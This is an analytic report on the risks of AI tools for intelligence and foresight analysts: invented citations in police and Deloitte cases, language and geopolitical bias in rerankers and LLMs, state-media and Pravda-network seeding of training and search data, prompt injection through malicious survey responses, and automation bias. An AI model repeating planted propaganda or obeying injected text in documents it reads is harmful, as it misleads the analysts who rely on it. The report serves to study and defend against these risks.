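The match probably didn't cause the ban. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the advisory group made its decision a week before it received the document, and that the police's spoken briefings hadn't mentioned the match. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, nevertheless thought the document's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The group also intended to use the document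 to reassess the risk from scratch on 24 October, and the ban stayed in place.

Other AI output may have had more influence. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee drew on confidential evidence that some of the force's claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024, also came from a Copilot query. A commander included some of these claims in a letter to the advisory group's chair on 10 October, six days before the group's decision.

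People also introduced errors. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 officers at the Ajax match. The letter of 10 October put the number at 2,000, and the document of 23 October put it at 5,000, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption". The document also claimed that Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river. In the Dutch account, one Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies and traced only the West Ham match to AI. The MPs thought that AI had produced more of the false claims, but they didn't identify the origin of every claim.

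Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure and that the operation's intelligence commander did not help prepare the document. He also concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the assessment. If so, officers who already saw these supporters as dangerous had little reason to question another claim about their past.

On 1 December Guildford told MPs that the claim about the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that the force didn't use AI and that a Google search was to blame. By his account, he learned that Copilot had been used on 9 January, although the Home Affairs Committee understood that others in the force had disclosed this internally by the 6th. The committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. Nobody had labelled the claim so that the chief constable could see where it came from four months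 later.

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. The force has since banned the use of AI for similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

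### Deloitte's references

In the Australian case, a contractor used a tool that its client had supplied. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review whether the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers worked as intended. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cost A$440,000 and cited academic works that don't exist.

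Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. Storyboard18 also says that Deloitte's report cited a fabricated court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, but the case is real and concerns "robo-debt", an earlier scheme for recovering welfare payments. The Australian Financial Review, in a story linked from *Deloitte AI report* (2025), complained of a suspected invented quotation from the case. If the newspaper was right, checking only that the case existed would not have revealed the error.

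The newspaper broke the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. Deloitte wrote to the department that day to say that the problems were limited to footnotes and references, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. The released letters show that the firm didn't at first tell the department that generative AI had caused the errors, and later wrongly claimed that it had. The finance department also asked questions, according to a letter headed *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report dated 4 July 2025* (2025). In *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), its letter to Deloitte, the employment department warned that the citation errors risked undermining the report's substance and credibility.

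In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps". The department held the licence for the tools, which ran on its own cloud service. Secure hosting protects a department's data, but it doesn't stop a model from inventing references. Deloitte has told others that people must always review AI output, but the public accounts don't establish exactly when the false references entered the draft or which of the firm's reviewers saw them.

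The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations corrected the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) twice. According to Region, an Australian news site, the department posted a new version on 3 October that removed more than a dozen of the earlier errors. On its page for the review, the department described these changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. It replaced that version on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

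In both cases, an outsider with specialist knowledge exposed errors that were easy to confirm by checking whether a match or an article existed. Overstated trends and missing dissenting studies rarely make the news, so public scandals are probably a misleading guide to which faults are most common.

### How much source documents help

Platforms that answer from retrieved documents should reduce invented citations more than other errors. In a closed collection, software can compare every citation with the list of documents and reject any that isn't there. That check would have caught a non-existent article in Deloitte's report, provided the collection was complete enough. Invented details are harder to remove. The LLMs that Ruan and colleagues tested on research proposals invented terms even when given the text.

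Software that cites real documents can still attach them to claims they don't support. When the EBU and BBC tested assistants that can search the web and link to what they find, sourcing was still the most common serious problem.

Giving a model the source documents does little by itself to prevent overstatement. The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested worked directly from the texts, the best case for retrieval, and still stated the findings too broadly. If a platform were asked to quote the original sentence beside each claim, readers would at least see any caveat in that sentence.

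None of these studies ran the same model on the same questions with and without documents, so they can't show how large any of the reductions is. They also give no rate for hidden disagreement. The closest measure is the journalists' judgement of context, which covers much more than conflicts between sources.

Retrieval can hide disagreement between sources, because the LLM receives only a few passages. Suppose ten passages are equally relevant to the officer's question about cables, nine report detecting boats and one reports the Danish failure. If the system picks five of them at random, it leaves out the Danish passage half the time, and the LLM can't mention the failure. Even when the passage is included, the LLM may leave it out of the answer as a minor detail. The officer can ask separately for evidence that cables fail to detect boats, which starts a new search that ranks the Danish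 passage higher.

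## What biases does the sifting introduce, and can outsiders exploit it?

Random errors in a platform's ratings partly cancel out for an analyst who reads many reports, but a bias skews the ratings the same way each time, so reading more doesn't help. Laboratory tests have found that AI systems tend to favour English documents and that their answers to political questions change with the language of the question. A UK transport department tested its tool for bias between groups of people and found none, but the test was small. No defence or intelligence agency appears to have published a bias test of its platform.

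### Which sources and languages get through

Bias can start with what a platform collects. The Canadian prototype for underwater sensing collected only English-language papers, so a team using it to compare countries could underrate those whose engineers publish mainly in other languages.

Collecting in many languages helps only if the ranking treats them equally. Many RAG systems use a second model, a reranker, to order the passages they fetch. *All Languages Matter* (2026), a laboratory study, found that with one reranker about 60% of the documents were in English or the language of the question. It concluded that rerankers respond heavily to language itself instead of judging relevance equally across languages, though the 60% share alone could also mean that the good documents were in those languages.

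*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found a similar preference in the LLMs that write the answers. These models cited English documents more accurately than documents in other languages, and the gap was widest for languages with little available text. The preference was stronger when documents appeared in certain positions among the passages. Even models trained specifically on many languages had it.

### Four articles and one press release

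Suppose an analyst asks in English whether the expansion of a Caspian Sea port is on schedule. The port authority has said in a press release that it is, and a news agency and three trade websites have rewritten the release in English. A reporter for a regional Kazakh-language newspaper went to the port and found that dredging had stopped in March. All the numbers below are invented, and a real reranker has no separate language bonus, because any language preference is part of its single score.

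| Document | Relevance | Effect of language | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency, in English | 0.84 | +0.10 | 0.94 |
| Trade website A, in English | 0.82 | +0.10 | 0.92 |
| Trade website B, in English | 0.81 | +0.10 | 0.91 |
| Trade website C, in English | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.90 |
| Regional newspaper, in Kazakh | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |

The newspaper report is the most relevant document but ranks last. If the system passes only the top four documents to the LLM, the analyst reads that the expansion is on schedule, with four citations supporting the claim.

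The repetition also makes the claim look much better supported than it is. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that the work is on schedule, and that a report of good progress is three times as likely when it is on schedule as when it isn't. Four independent reports would multiply the odds by 3⁴, or 81, making the analyst about 99% sure. Four rewrites of one press release multiply them only by 3, which gives 75%. If the Kazakh report is four times as likely to appear when the work has stopped, adding it brings the odds down to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

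### Does accuracy depend on who wrote the text?

The UK Department for Transport has published an unusually detailed test of this question. It receives large numbers of written comments in about 55 public consultations a year, and built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) to sort them. Its partners were the Alan Turing Institute and, according to Google, Google Cloud. Several runs of Google's Gemini models process the comments in shuffled order and suggest themes, and a further step merges the suggestions. Officials then read a random sample of comments and correct the list. Finally, several LLM runs label each comment with the themes it mentions, and a label counts only if most runs assign it.

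The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool, without human help, found 75% of the 165 themes that people had identified in 11 sets of comments. The share ranged from 57% to 85% across questions. When the tool assigned themes to comments, its average F1 score was 0.75. Its assignments matched those of human markers about as often as the markers' matched one another's.

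For the bias test, the evaluators used 3,612 answers to three questions from people recruited online. They compared the tool's accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language, and found no evidence of systematic differences. Together these characteristics explained about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy. The tool was more accurate on answers from Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than on those from white respondents, by less than three percentage points. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported that accuracy was lower for some groups, but the magazine probably mistook the question the evaluators asked for their finding.

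The result is still weak evidence that such tools treat everyone equally. For people whose main language isn't English, the estimate was one point lower, with a margin of error of about four points, so the gap could be as large as five points. Only 11 respondents were 70 or older, and only seven had no formal qualifications. All respondents could write well enough to take part in online surveys. The evaluators also didn't test whether the tool overlooks themes that matter mainly to one group. That error is closer to missing a weak signal than wrongly assigning a known theme is.

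The findings apply only partly to security work. All the bias-test answers were in English, while a foresight team may collect material in fifty languages. One live pilot covered 377 comments from residents of Kharkiv, but government translators put these into English before the tool read them. The tool's high agreement with human markers in that pilot therefore doesn't show how well it reads Ukrainian.

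Majority voting removes only errors that the models don't share. If three models each make errors 10% of the time, independently, at least two of them will be wrong together 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. CAT's voters all came from the Gemini family, so they probably share some errors, though voting did improve the results. The Department for Transport found that the models rated every theme assignment it checked as almost certain, even those that reviewers thought wrong. A team therefore can't rely on a model's stated confidence to reveal a bias.

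The test method applies to foresight platforms better than the result does. A foresight team could have people who read Kazakh, Norwegian and Arabic label a few hundred documents in each language, then compare the platform's accuracy across the three.

### What the scoring rewards

Instructions to an LLM also favour some documents over others. Dstl's prompts focus on defence potential, so the LLM may undervalue civilian findings. Dstl hasn't published a comparison of different prompt wordings.

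The embedding models that turn text into numbers may also introduce bias. In *Geopolitical Parallax* (Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan, 2025), Chinese and Western embedding models gave systematically different ratings of the quality and subjectivity of news on politically sensitive topics, such as Palestine, or Chinese and US media coverage of each other's countries. A ministry that has carefully chosen its LLM may not know whose embedding model the platform uses to search.

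### How models differ on foreign policy

Once a platform has found the documents, analysts may ask it what they imply. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has worked with the data company Scale AI to test how LLMs judge foreign-policy choices. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country rejects a border treaty and must choose between accepting the border and sending troops into the disputed area. The researchers changed the countries in each scenario to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models.

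Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In scenarios with two options, those three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. With three options, the small version of Llama 3.1 chose force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger one. Teams that run a small model on their own machines may therefore get different judgements from those of the larger model they tried first. A 2026 conference version, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, added DeepSeek V3, which was also among the more escalatory models.

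A successor study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), put 151 scenarios to eight newer models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. A May commentary from CSIS, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, put DeepSeek's figure for use above 10%, but it described a comparison of seven models, and the later paper gives its methods and data in full.

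The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. In the earlier test, the United States was among the countries that models most often told to use force. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that a tilt on one subject doesn't reliably predict the tilt on another. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a difference between countries isn't proof of bias. Some answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which is sensible for an adviser to consider.

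Wording and chance also affected the answers. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT and GLM. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of the questions.

Neither benchmark tested models on sorting or summarising documents, and neither has correct answers to mark against. Both used only English, and even the newer models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the latest. The results matter most for platforms that draft implications or score how serious a development is. An analyst who asks such a platform once cannot tell whether a second run would give the same answer.

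### How state media reaches a model

A model also learns from its training text which descriptions of the world are ordinary. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traced how Chinese state media enters that text by comparing a large public collection of Chinese web pages with news articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among pages that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

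They then trained a small open model, Llama 2 13B, on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other Chinese news on the same topics and dates also shifted the answers, but less. The model had seen little Chinese before this concentrated training, so a large commercial model would probably shift less from the same number of articles.

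The researchers couldn't alter commercial models' training, so they compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people judged the answers without knowing which language each came from, and rated the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the media was less free. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all together. The main audits date from 2023 and 2024, and Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

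Language also affects models' answers about the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. He subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score between −100 and 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

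The pattern roughly matched public opinion of Russia and countries' aid to Ukraine. Chupilkin suggests wartime propaganda in the training text as one explanation, but he didn't trace any answer back to propaganda. In languages with little training text, the models may also have interpreted the statements less accurately and given middling scores to both sides, which would move the result towards zero.

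In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models conflicting national accounts of historical events and found that the models favoured particular countries' versions. Simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect, so asking a model to be neutral is unlikely to be enough.

### Planted material

China's influence on training text may be a side effect of controlling its own media, but some researchers think Russia is targeting AI systems deliberately. Planted text can reach a platform through a model's training data, where it is hard to trace, or through a web search, where a team can find the page and remove it.

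The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, about as many as Dstl's pipeline triages in a year. NewsGuard said the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who named this practice "LLM grooming" were more cautious and described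 it as a potential aim.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the figure and the explanation. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as false together with claims they had repeated. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Some of these answers presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

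They blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever exists. All 34 citations came from the ten prompts about obscure claims, and none from the three about claims that the press had widely debunked. About one in nine answers to the obscure prompts cited a Pravda site. Most chatbot users seldom ask such narrow questions, but foresight teams are more exposed because their weak signals often lie in subjects that few people have written about. The sample is small and the chatbots date from April 2025, but *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported in July 2026 that researchers had found leading chatbots still citing Pravda sites.

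A hostile document can also contain text meant to act as an instruction to the LLM that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. The Department for Transport has been testing CAT against malicious survey responses of this kind. Intelligence collections face a similar risk whenever they take in material that an adversary can write.

### Vetting sources and recording their origin

The simplest defence is to collect only from approved sources, but a strict list would also exclude the Kazakh newspaper and the cod paper. Blocking known propaganda sites excludes fewer useful sources but misses copies posted elsewhere. Only 12% of the pages that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site.

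Their matching method could provide a better check. Software can compare long runs of words to find documents that share text, then count each group as one source. In the port example, the four English articles would take up one of the four places, and the Kazakh report would reach the LLM. Word matching can miss text that has been thoroughly rewritten or translated, so someone still has to ask where a claim first appeared.

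An analyst can also ask the question in Kazakh, because rerankers tend to favour documents in the question's language. The answer may then change too, so it is safer to use the Kazakh question only to find documents and to read the key passages in translation. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines warn users about data voids and pass the warnings on to chatbots. A foresight platform could give a similar warning when everything it has found on a topic comes from one origin.

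Provenance records help after a planted document has got through. For each document, the platform would store the original address, the date of collection, the language, the translator and any documents that share its text. If a website later turns out to be a front, the team can find every summary and briefing that relied on it. This matters most for systems like NATO's PM-ADM, where deleting the false document would leave in place any conclusions the software had drawn from it.

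## How much checking do the tools need, and does checking catch the errors?

Checking an AI summary can take longer than reading the documents, and people who check still accept some wrong answers. The verification burden, meaning the time and skill people need to check AI output before relying on it, depends on how often the tool errs and how long each claim takes to check. No defence or intelligence agency appears to have published either number for its own analysts. The evidence comes from a survey of foresight practitioners; experiments with cadets, office workers and the general public; and one small trial in which serving intelligence analysts judged images, not documents.

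### What foresight practitioners report

In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. The Forum published the results that November in *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of these, 69% applied it to trend analysis, 63% to scenarios and 60% to horizon scanning. About half of respondents relied on off-the-shelf products, and the one they named most often was Copilot, the assistant that West Midlands Police used.

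Users valued AI mainly for saving time, but there is only one figure for how much. The World Economic Forum puts the gain at about 10–15%, or roughly four or five hours in a 40-hour week. The figure comes from a passage about the majority of users, who use AI only for simple research tasks. It is unclear from the passage who made the estimate or whether it allows for time spent checking.

The most common complaint, at 30% of mentions, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12% concerned transparency and verification. Practitioners said that the tools hide their sources and reasoning, which turns the work into an audit. These percentages seem to be shares of comments, not of people, so they don't show how many practitioners find checking difficult. Among those already using AI, 27% (about 30 people, if every user answered) said their organisation had formal ethical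 guidelines.

The survey collected only opinions, and its organisers recruited respondents through the professional networks of the OECD's government foresight community, the Forum and the Dubai Future Foundation. People who join such networks and answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than most of their colleagues. The results also don't separate defence teams from other public bodies. In the private sector, 93% of respondents thought they had the right skills to use AI in foresight, against 53% in the public sector, but the survey didn't test whether the more confident respondents caught more mistakes.

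### When does checking cost more than it saves?

Net time saved is the reading time that a tool spares an analyst, minus the time the analyst then spends checking claims, tracing sources for the ones that fail, and correcting the text. For a summary with *n* claims,

net time saved = *R* − *n*(*c* + *e*(*t* + *f*)),

where *R* is the reading time avoided, *c* the time to check one claim, *e* the share of claims that turn out to be wrong, *t* the time to trace what the sources really support and *f* the time to fix the text.

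Suppose an analyst would need six hours to read a stack of papers, but instead gets a summary with 50 claims. Checking each claim against its source takes four minutes, and each wrong claim takes another 20 minutes to trace and 10 to correct.

| Claims that are wrong | Checking | Tracing and correcting | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 200 minutes | 60 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 10% | 200 minutes | 150 minutes | 10 minutes |
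| 20% | 200 minutes | 300 minutes | −140 minutes |

With these invented numbers, the tool saves time only if fewer than about 11% of its claims are wrong. If 6% are wrong, as the broadcasters' test of news answers might imply, the analyst would save 70 minutes, about a fifth of the six hours the tool first seemed to save. The error rate will also vary by subject, so a tool may save time on English-language patents but not on regional newspapers in Kazakh.

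The formula assumes that the analyst checks everything and notices every error. An analyst who checks nothing saves the full six hours whatever the error rate. Surveys that ask how much time AI saves, but not how much people check, will therefore get the largest figures from the people who check least.

### Who measured the savings?

Most published figures come from people who built, sold or chose the tool.

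| Published saving | Who measured it | How | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow 10–15% faster | Foresight practitioners | Survey, basis not explained | Foresight teams in 55 countries |
| "Hundreds of analyst hours" | Faculty, the supplier | Not explained | UK defence laboratory |
| 80% less time on the daily post | The developers at NATO | Not explained | NATO headquarters |
| A three-hour check now takes ten minutes | One user of GAMECHANGER | Personal estimate | US defence policy, unclassified |
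| 50% less reading, on average | The Newcastle team that built the tool | Replay of past searches with known answers | Mostly civilian health scans |

The Newcastle figure comes from the best method, because the team had an answer key and reported the collections on which the tool failed. But it measures only *R* in the formula, the documents that nobody had to open. None of the other published figures comes with an account of the time spent on checking. The UK Department for Transport compared its consultation tool with human markers. This is better evidence than users' impressions, but close agreement with the markers doesn't measure how long officials spend correcting the tool's list of themes.

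Research on open-source intelligence has a similar gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews work on AI in that field and finds no paper that tested whether decisions made with AI support were faster, better calibrated or more accurate. It criticises the literature for not clearly separating drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. One system in the review cited its sources with 96% accuracy, which still means about two bad citations in a report with 50. In another evaluation, models could produce structured drafts, but none of their reports on who was behind a complex cyberattack would have been acceptable to analysts.

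When AI helps analysts work faster, it can also create a backlog for reviewers. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, an analyst may get correlations from an AI tool in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, for someone to validate the sourcing or for a manager to approve the product. If reviewers can clear ten drafts a week and AI lets analysts write fifteen, the backlog grows by five every week. Reviewers under that pressure will probably check each draft less thoroughly.

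### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences, and finds that this bias can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

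*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a security task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten planes, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

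People who knew least about AI switched their answer after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with some background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as overconfidence in people who have learned a little about AI but not yet its limits. Because some of the advice was right, these rates measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

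*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier public sample who had attended university. It measured errors only in the easier rounds, where anyone could check the plane against a guide. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of 1,592 trials. That is about as many trials as 702 people would produce if the total included every easy round with AI advice, right or wrong. If so, and if about half the advice was wrong, the public accepted about 18% of the wrong advice, although they could have checked it.

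Cadets were less than half as likely to make this error, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). They also switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't establish training as the cause, although the headline credits it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of exposure to AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice planes right, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice were less likely to switch. Knowledge of aircraft may therefore explain as much of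 the cadets' advantage as knowledge of AI does. This is a concern for foresight teams, whose members have to read outside their own fields. An engineer who works on fibre optics might doubt a summary claiming that old seabed cables detect submarines, but a generalist probably wouldn't. Horowitz also told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

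Better tools may make people worse at checking. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. For example, if a tool gets 10% of its claims wrong and a wary analyst catches 80% of the errors, 2% of the claims in the final text are wrong. If an improved tool gets only 2% wrong, but the analyst has stopped expecting errors and catches 30% of them, 1.4% of the claims in the final text are wrong. An 80% cut in the tool's errors would then reduce the errors in the final text by only 30%.

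Teams don't necessarily do better than individuals. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes research in which flight crews given wrong cues by an automated system followed them more often than crews with a paper checklist did, and talked less with one another before deciding. Foresight teams' review meetings depend on the same kind of talk.

Too little trust in a tool can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In foresight, an analyst who has caught a platform inventing a source may dismiss the next odd thing it reports, even though that could be an important finding.

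### Can the screen make people think?

Some designers hope that software can prompt its users to be more critical. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested this at Microsoft Research with 24 people who used AI to draw up a shortlist, half of them from charities' grant applications and half from films for a family movie night. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the items. In each task, half of the participants also saw a "provocation" beside each criterion, a warning of up to two sentences about its weaknesses or biases, which a separate AI prompt generated.

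Shortlisting is close to what a foresight analyst does with a platform's reading list. Drosos and colleagues were worried that people who use AI tend to end up with similar answers, which matters in foresight too. Shortlists did vary more with the warnings. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median similarity was 0.30 with warnings and 0.47 without for the charities, and 0.55 with and 0.77 without for the films. But these differences weren't statistically significant, and neither were the effects on overall scores for reflection and trust. In interviews and in comments they made while working, participants who saw the warnings did show signs of critical thinking, such as questioning the criteria.

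On one question, people who saw the warnings agreed less strongly than the others that they had considered whether the AI could be wrong, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale compared with 4.1. They also rated the system as more secure. They may have felt that the warnings made it less necessary to question the AI themselves. But with 30 questions on reflection alone, one or two would be likely to differ by chance, and the sample of 24 people was small. The study is a reason to test such warnings before buying them, but it doesn't support much more than that.

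### Trials with serving analysts

No controlled trial of intelligence analysts sifting documents with AI appears to be public. The closest published trial, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), tested how well 32 analysts employed by the US government could tell real images from AI-generated ones in 2024, before and after a 30-minute lesson on the signs of a fake. Their accuracy rose from 72% by 9 percentage points, though the gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points given the margin of error.

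Most of the improvement came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14 points. Assuming the analysts saw equal numbers of real and fake images, accuracy on the fakes rose by only about 4 points. The training seems mainly to have made them less likely to mistake real images for fakes. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain some of the gain. Spotting fake images is also quite different from spotting a missing caveat in a summary, which requires the reader to know or look up what the source says.

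A second experiment involved the right kind of staff but no AI. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, by Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, reports a trial with most of the national risk analysts in one European country. Training made them less prone to favour evidence for what they already believed, a bias the police inspectorate also found in the West Midlands case. The experiment also shows that a government can put its risk analysts through a proper trial, so no basic obstacle explains the lack of one for AI platforms.

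### Persuasion and delegation

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, has published two articles on these problems, both giving their authors' views and not the agency's. In June 2026, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argued in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that earlier technology gave analysts more material to think about, whereas generative AI takes part in the thinking. It can frame a problem and suggest possible answers before the analyst has formed a view.

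Pfaff expects several kinds of harm. AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. A model can produce many convincing hypotheses that are wrong. It may also steer analysts towards the mainstream interpretation, although tradecraft standards encourage dissent. Analysts with heavy workloads may accept drafts uncritically, and junior analysts who take their questions to a chatbot lose some of the discussions with mentors that used to teach them judgement.

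Pfaff's article is an argument rather than a set of findings, but the aircraft experiments support the part about overreliance. Its evidence that AI can't think is less persuasive. The article notes that an LLM, if asked, will generate a statement that it cannot produce new knowledge, but analysts shouldn't take that kind of confident output on trust.

The other article, *AI and Expertise*, is by a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin. It starts from the idea that intelligence is a form of delegation. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner can't inspect an enemy's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to see and interpret for them. By the same logic, an analyst who lets a platform do the reading delegates part of this work again. Unless somebody opens the documents, the policymaker may then be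 relying on an analyst who hasn't seen them either.

Loss of skill is harder to document than overreliance because it takes years to appear. The World Economic Forum lists "deskilling" as a risk for foresight, but it surveyed people only once, so it couldn't observe any decline. The net-time formula also leaves out this risk. It counts the six hours of reading only as time spent, but those hours also teach an analyst what a normal article on cod looks like, and so how to notice an abnormal one. If analysts lose that knowledge, each check will take longer and catch fewer errors, and the net time saving will shrink even if the tool stays the same.

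### Checking a sample

Since checking every claim can use up the time saved, a team may check only some of them. This works better for estimating a tool's error rate than for removing the errors from a particular briefing. Suppose 3 of a briefing's 50 claims are wrong. An analyst who checks ten at random has about an even chance of finding at least one of the three. For a 95% chance, the analyst would have to check 31, and might still miss the other two.

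Over a month, though, a team could check 200 claims drawn at random from all its briefings. If 12 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 6%, and the true rate would probably lie between 3% and 10%. The team could then put the estimate into the net-time formula to see whether the tool was worth keeping for that kind of work.

Random checks are as likely to cover a passing remark as a central finding. A sensible rule would be to check every claim that a conclusion depends on and sample the others. Any invented citation should also lead to a full check, because a draft that contains one has probably not been read carefully.

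### Asking a second model

A second model can compare each claim with its source and flag the doubtful ones. Suppose 5 of 50 claims are wrong, and the checker flags four of them along with about four of the 45 correct claims. The analyst then reviews about eight claims instead of 50, which takes about half an hour instead of more than three hours, but misses one error.

The saving depends on the checker making different mistakes from the model that wrote the text. If both models overlook the same caveats, the checker might flag only two of the five errors, and the analyst would get a short list that makes the text look more reliable than it is. Both the World Economic Forum and Pfaff recommend using several AI tools or models together, but neither offers a test of how many errors this catches. A classified network may have only one approved model. The survey's public-sector respondents also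 mentioned rules against putting sensitive documents into AI tools, which would limit checks with a second model.

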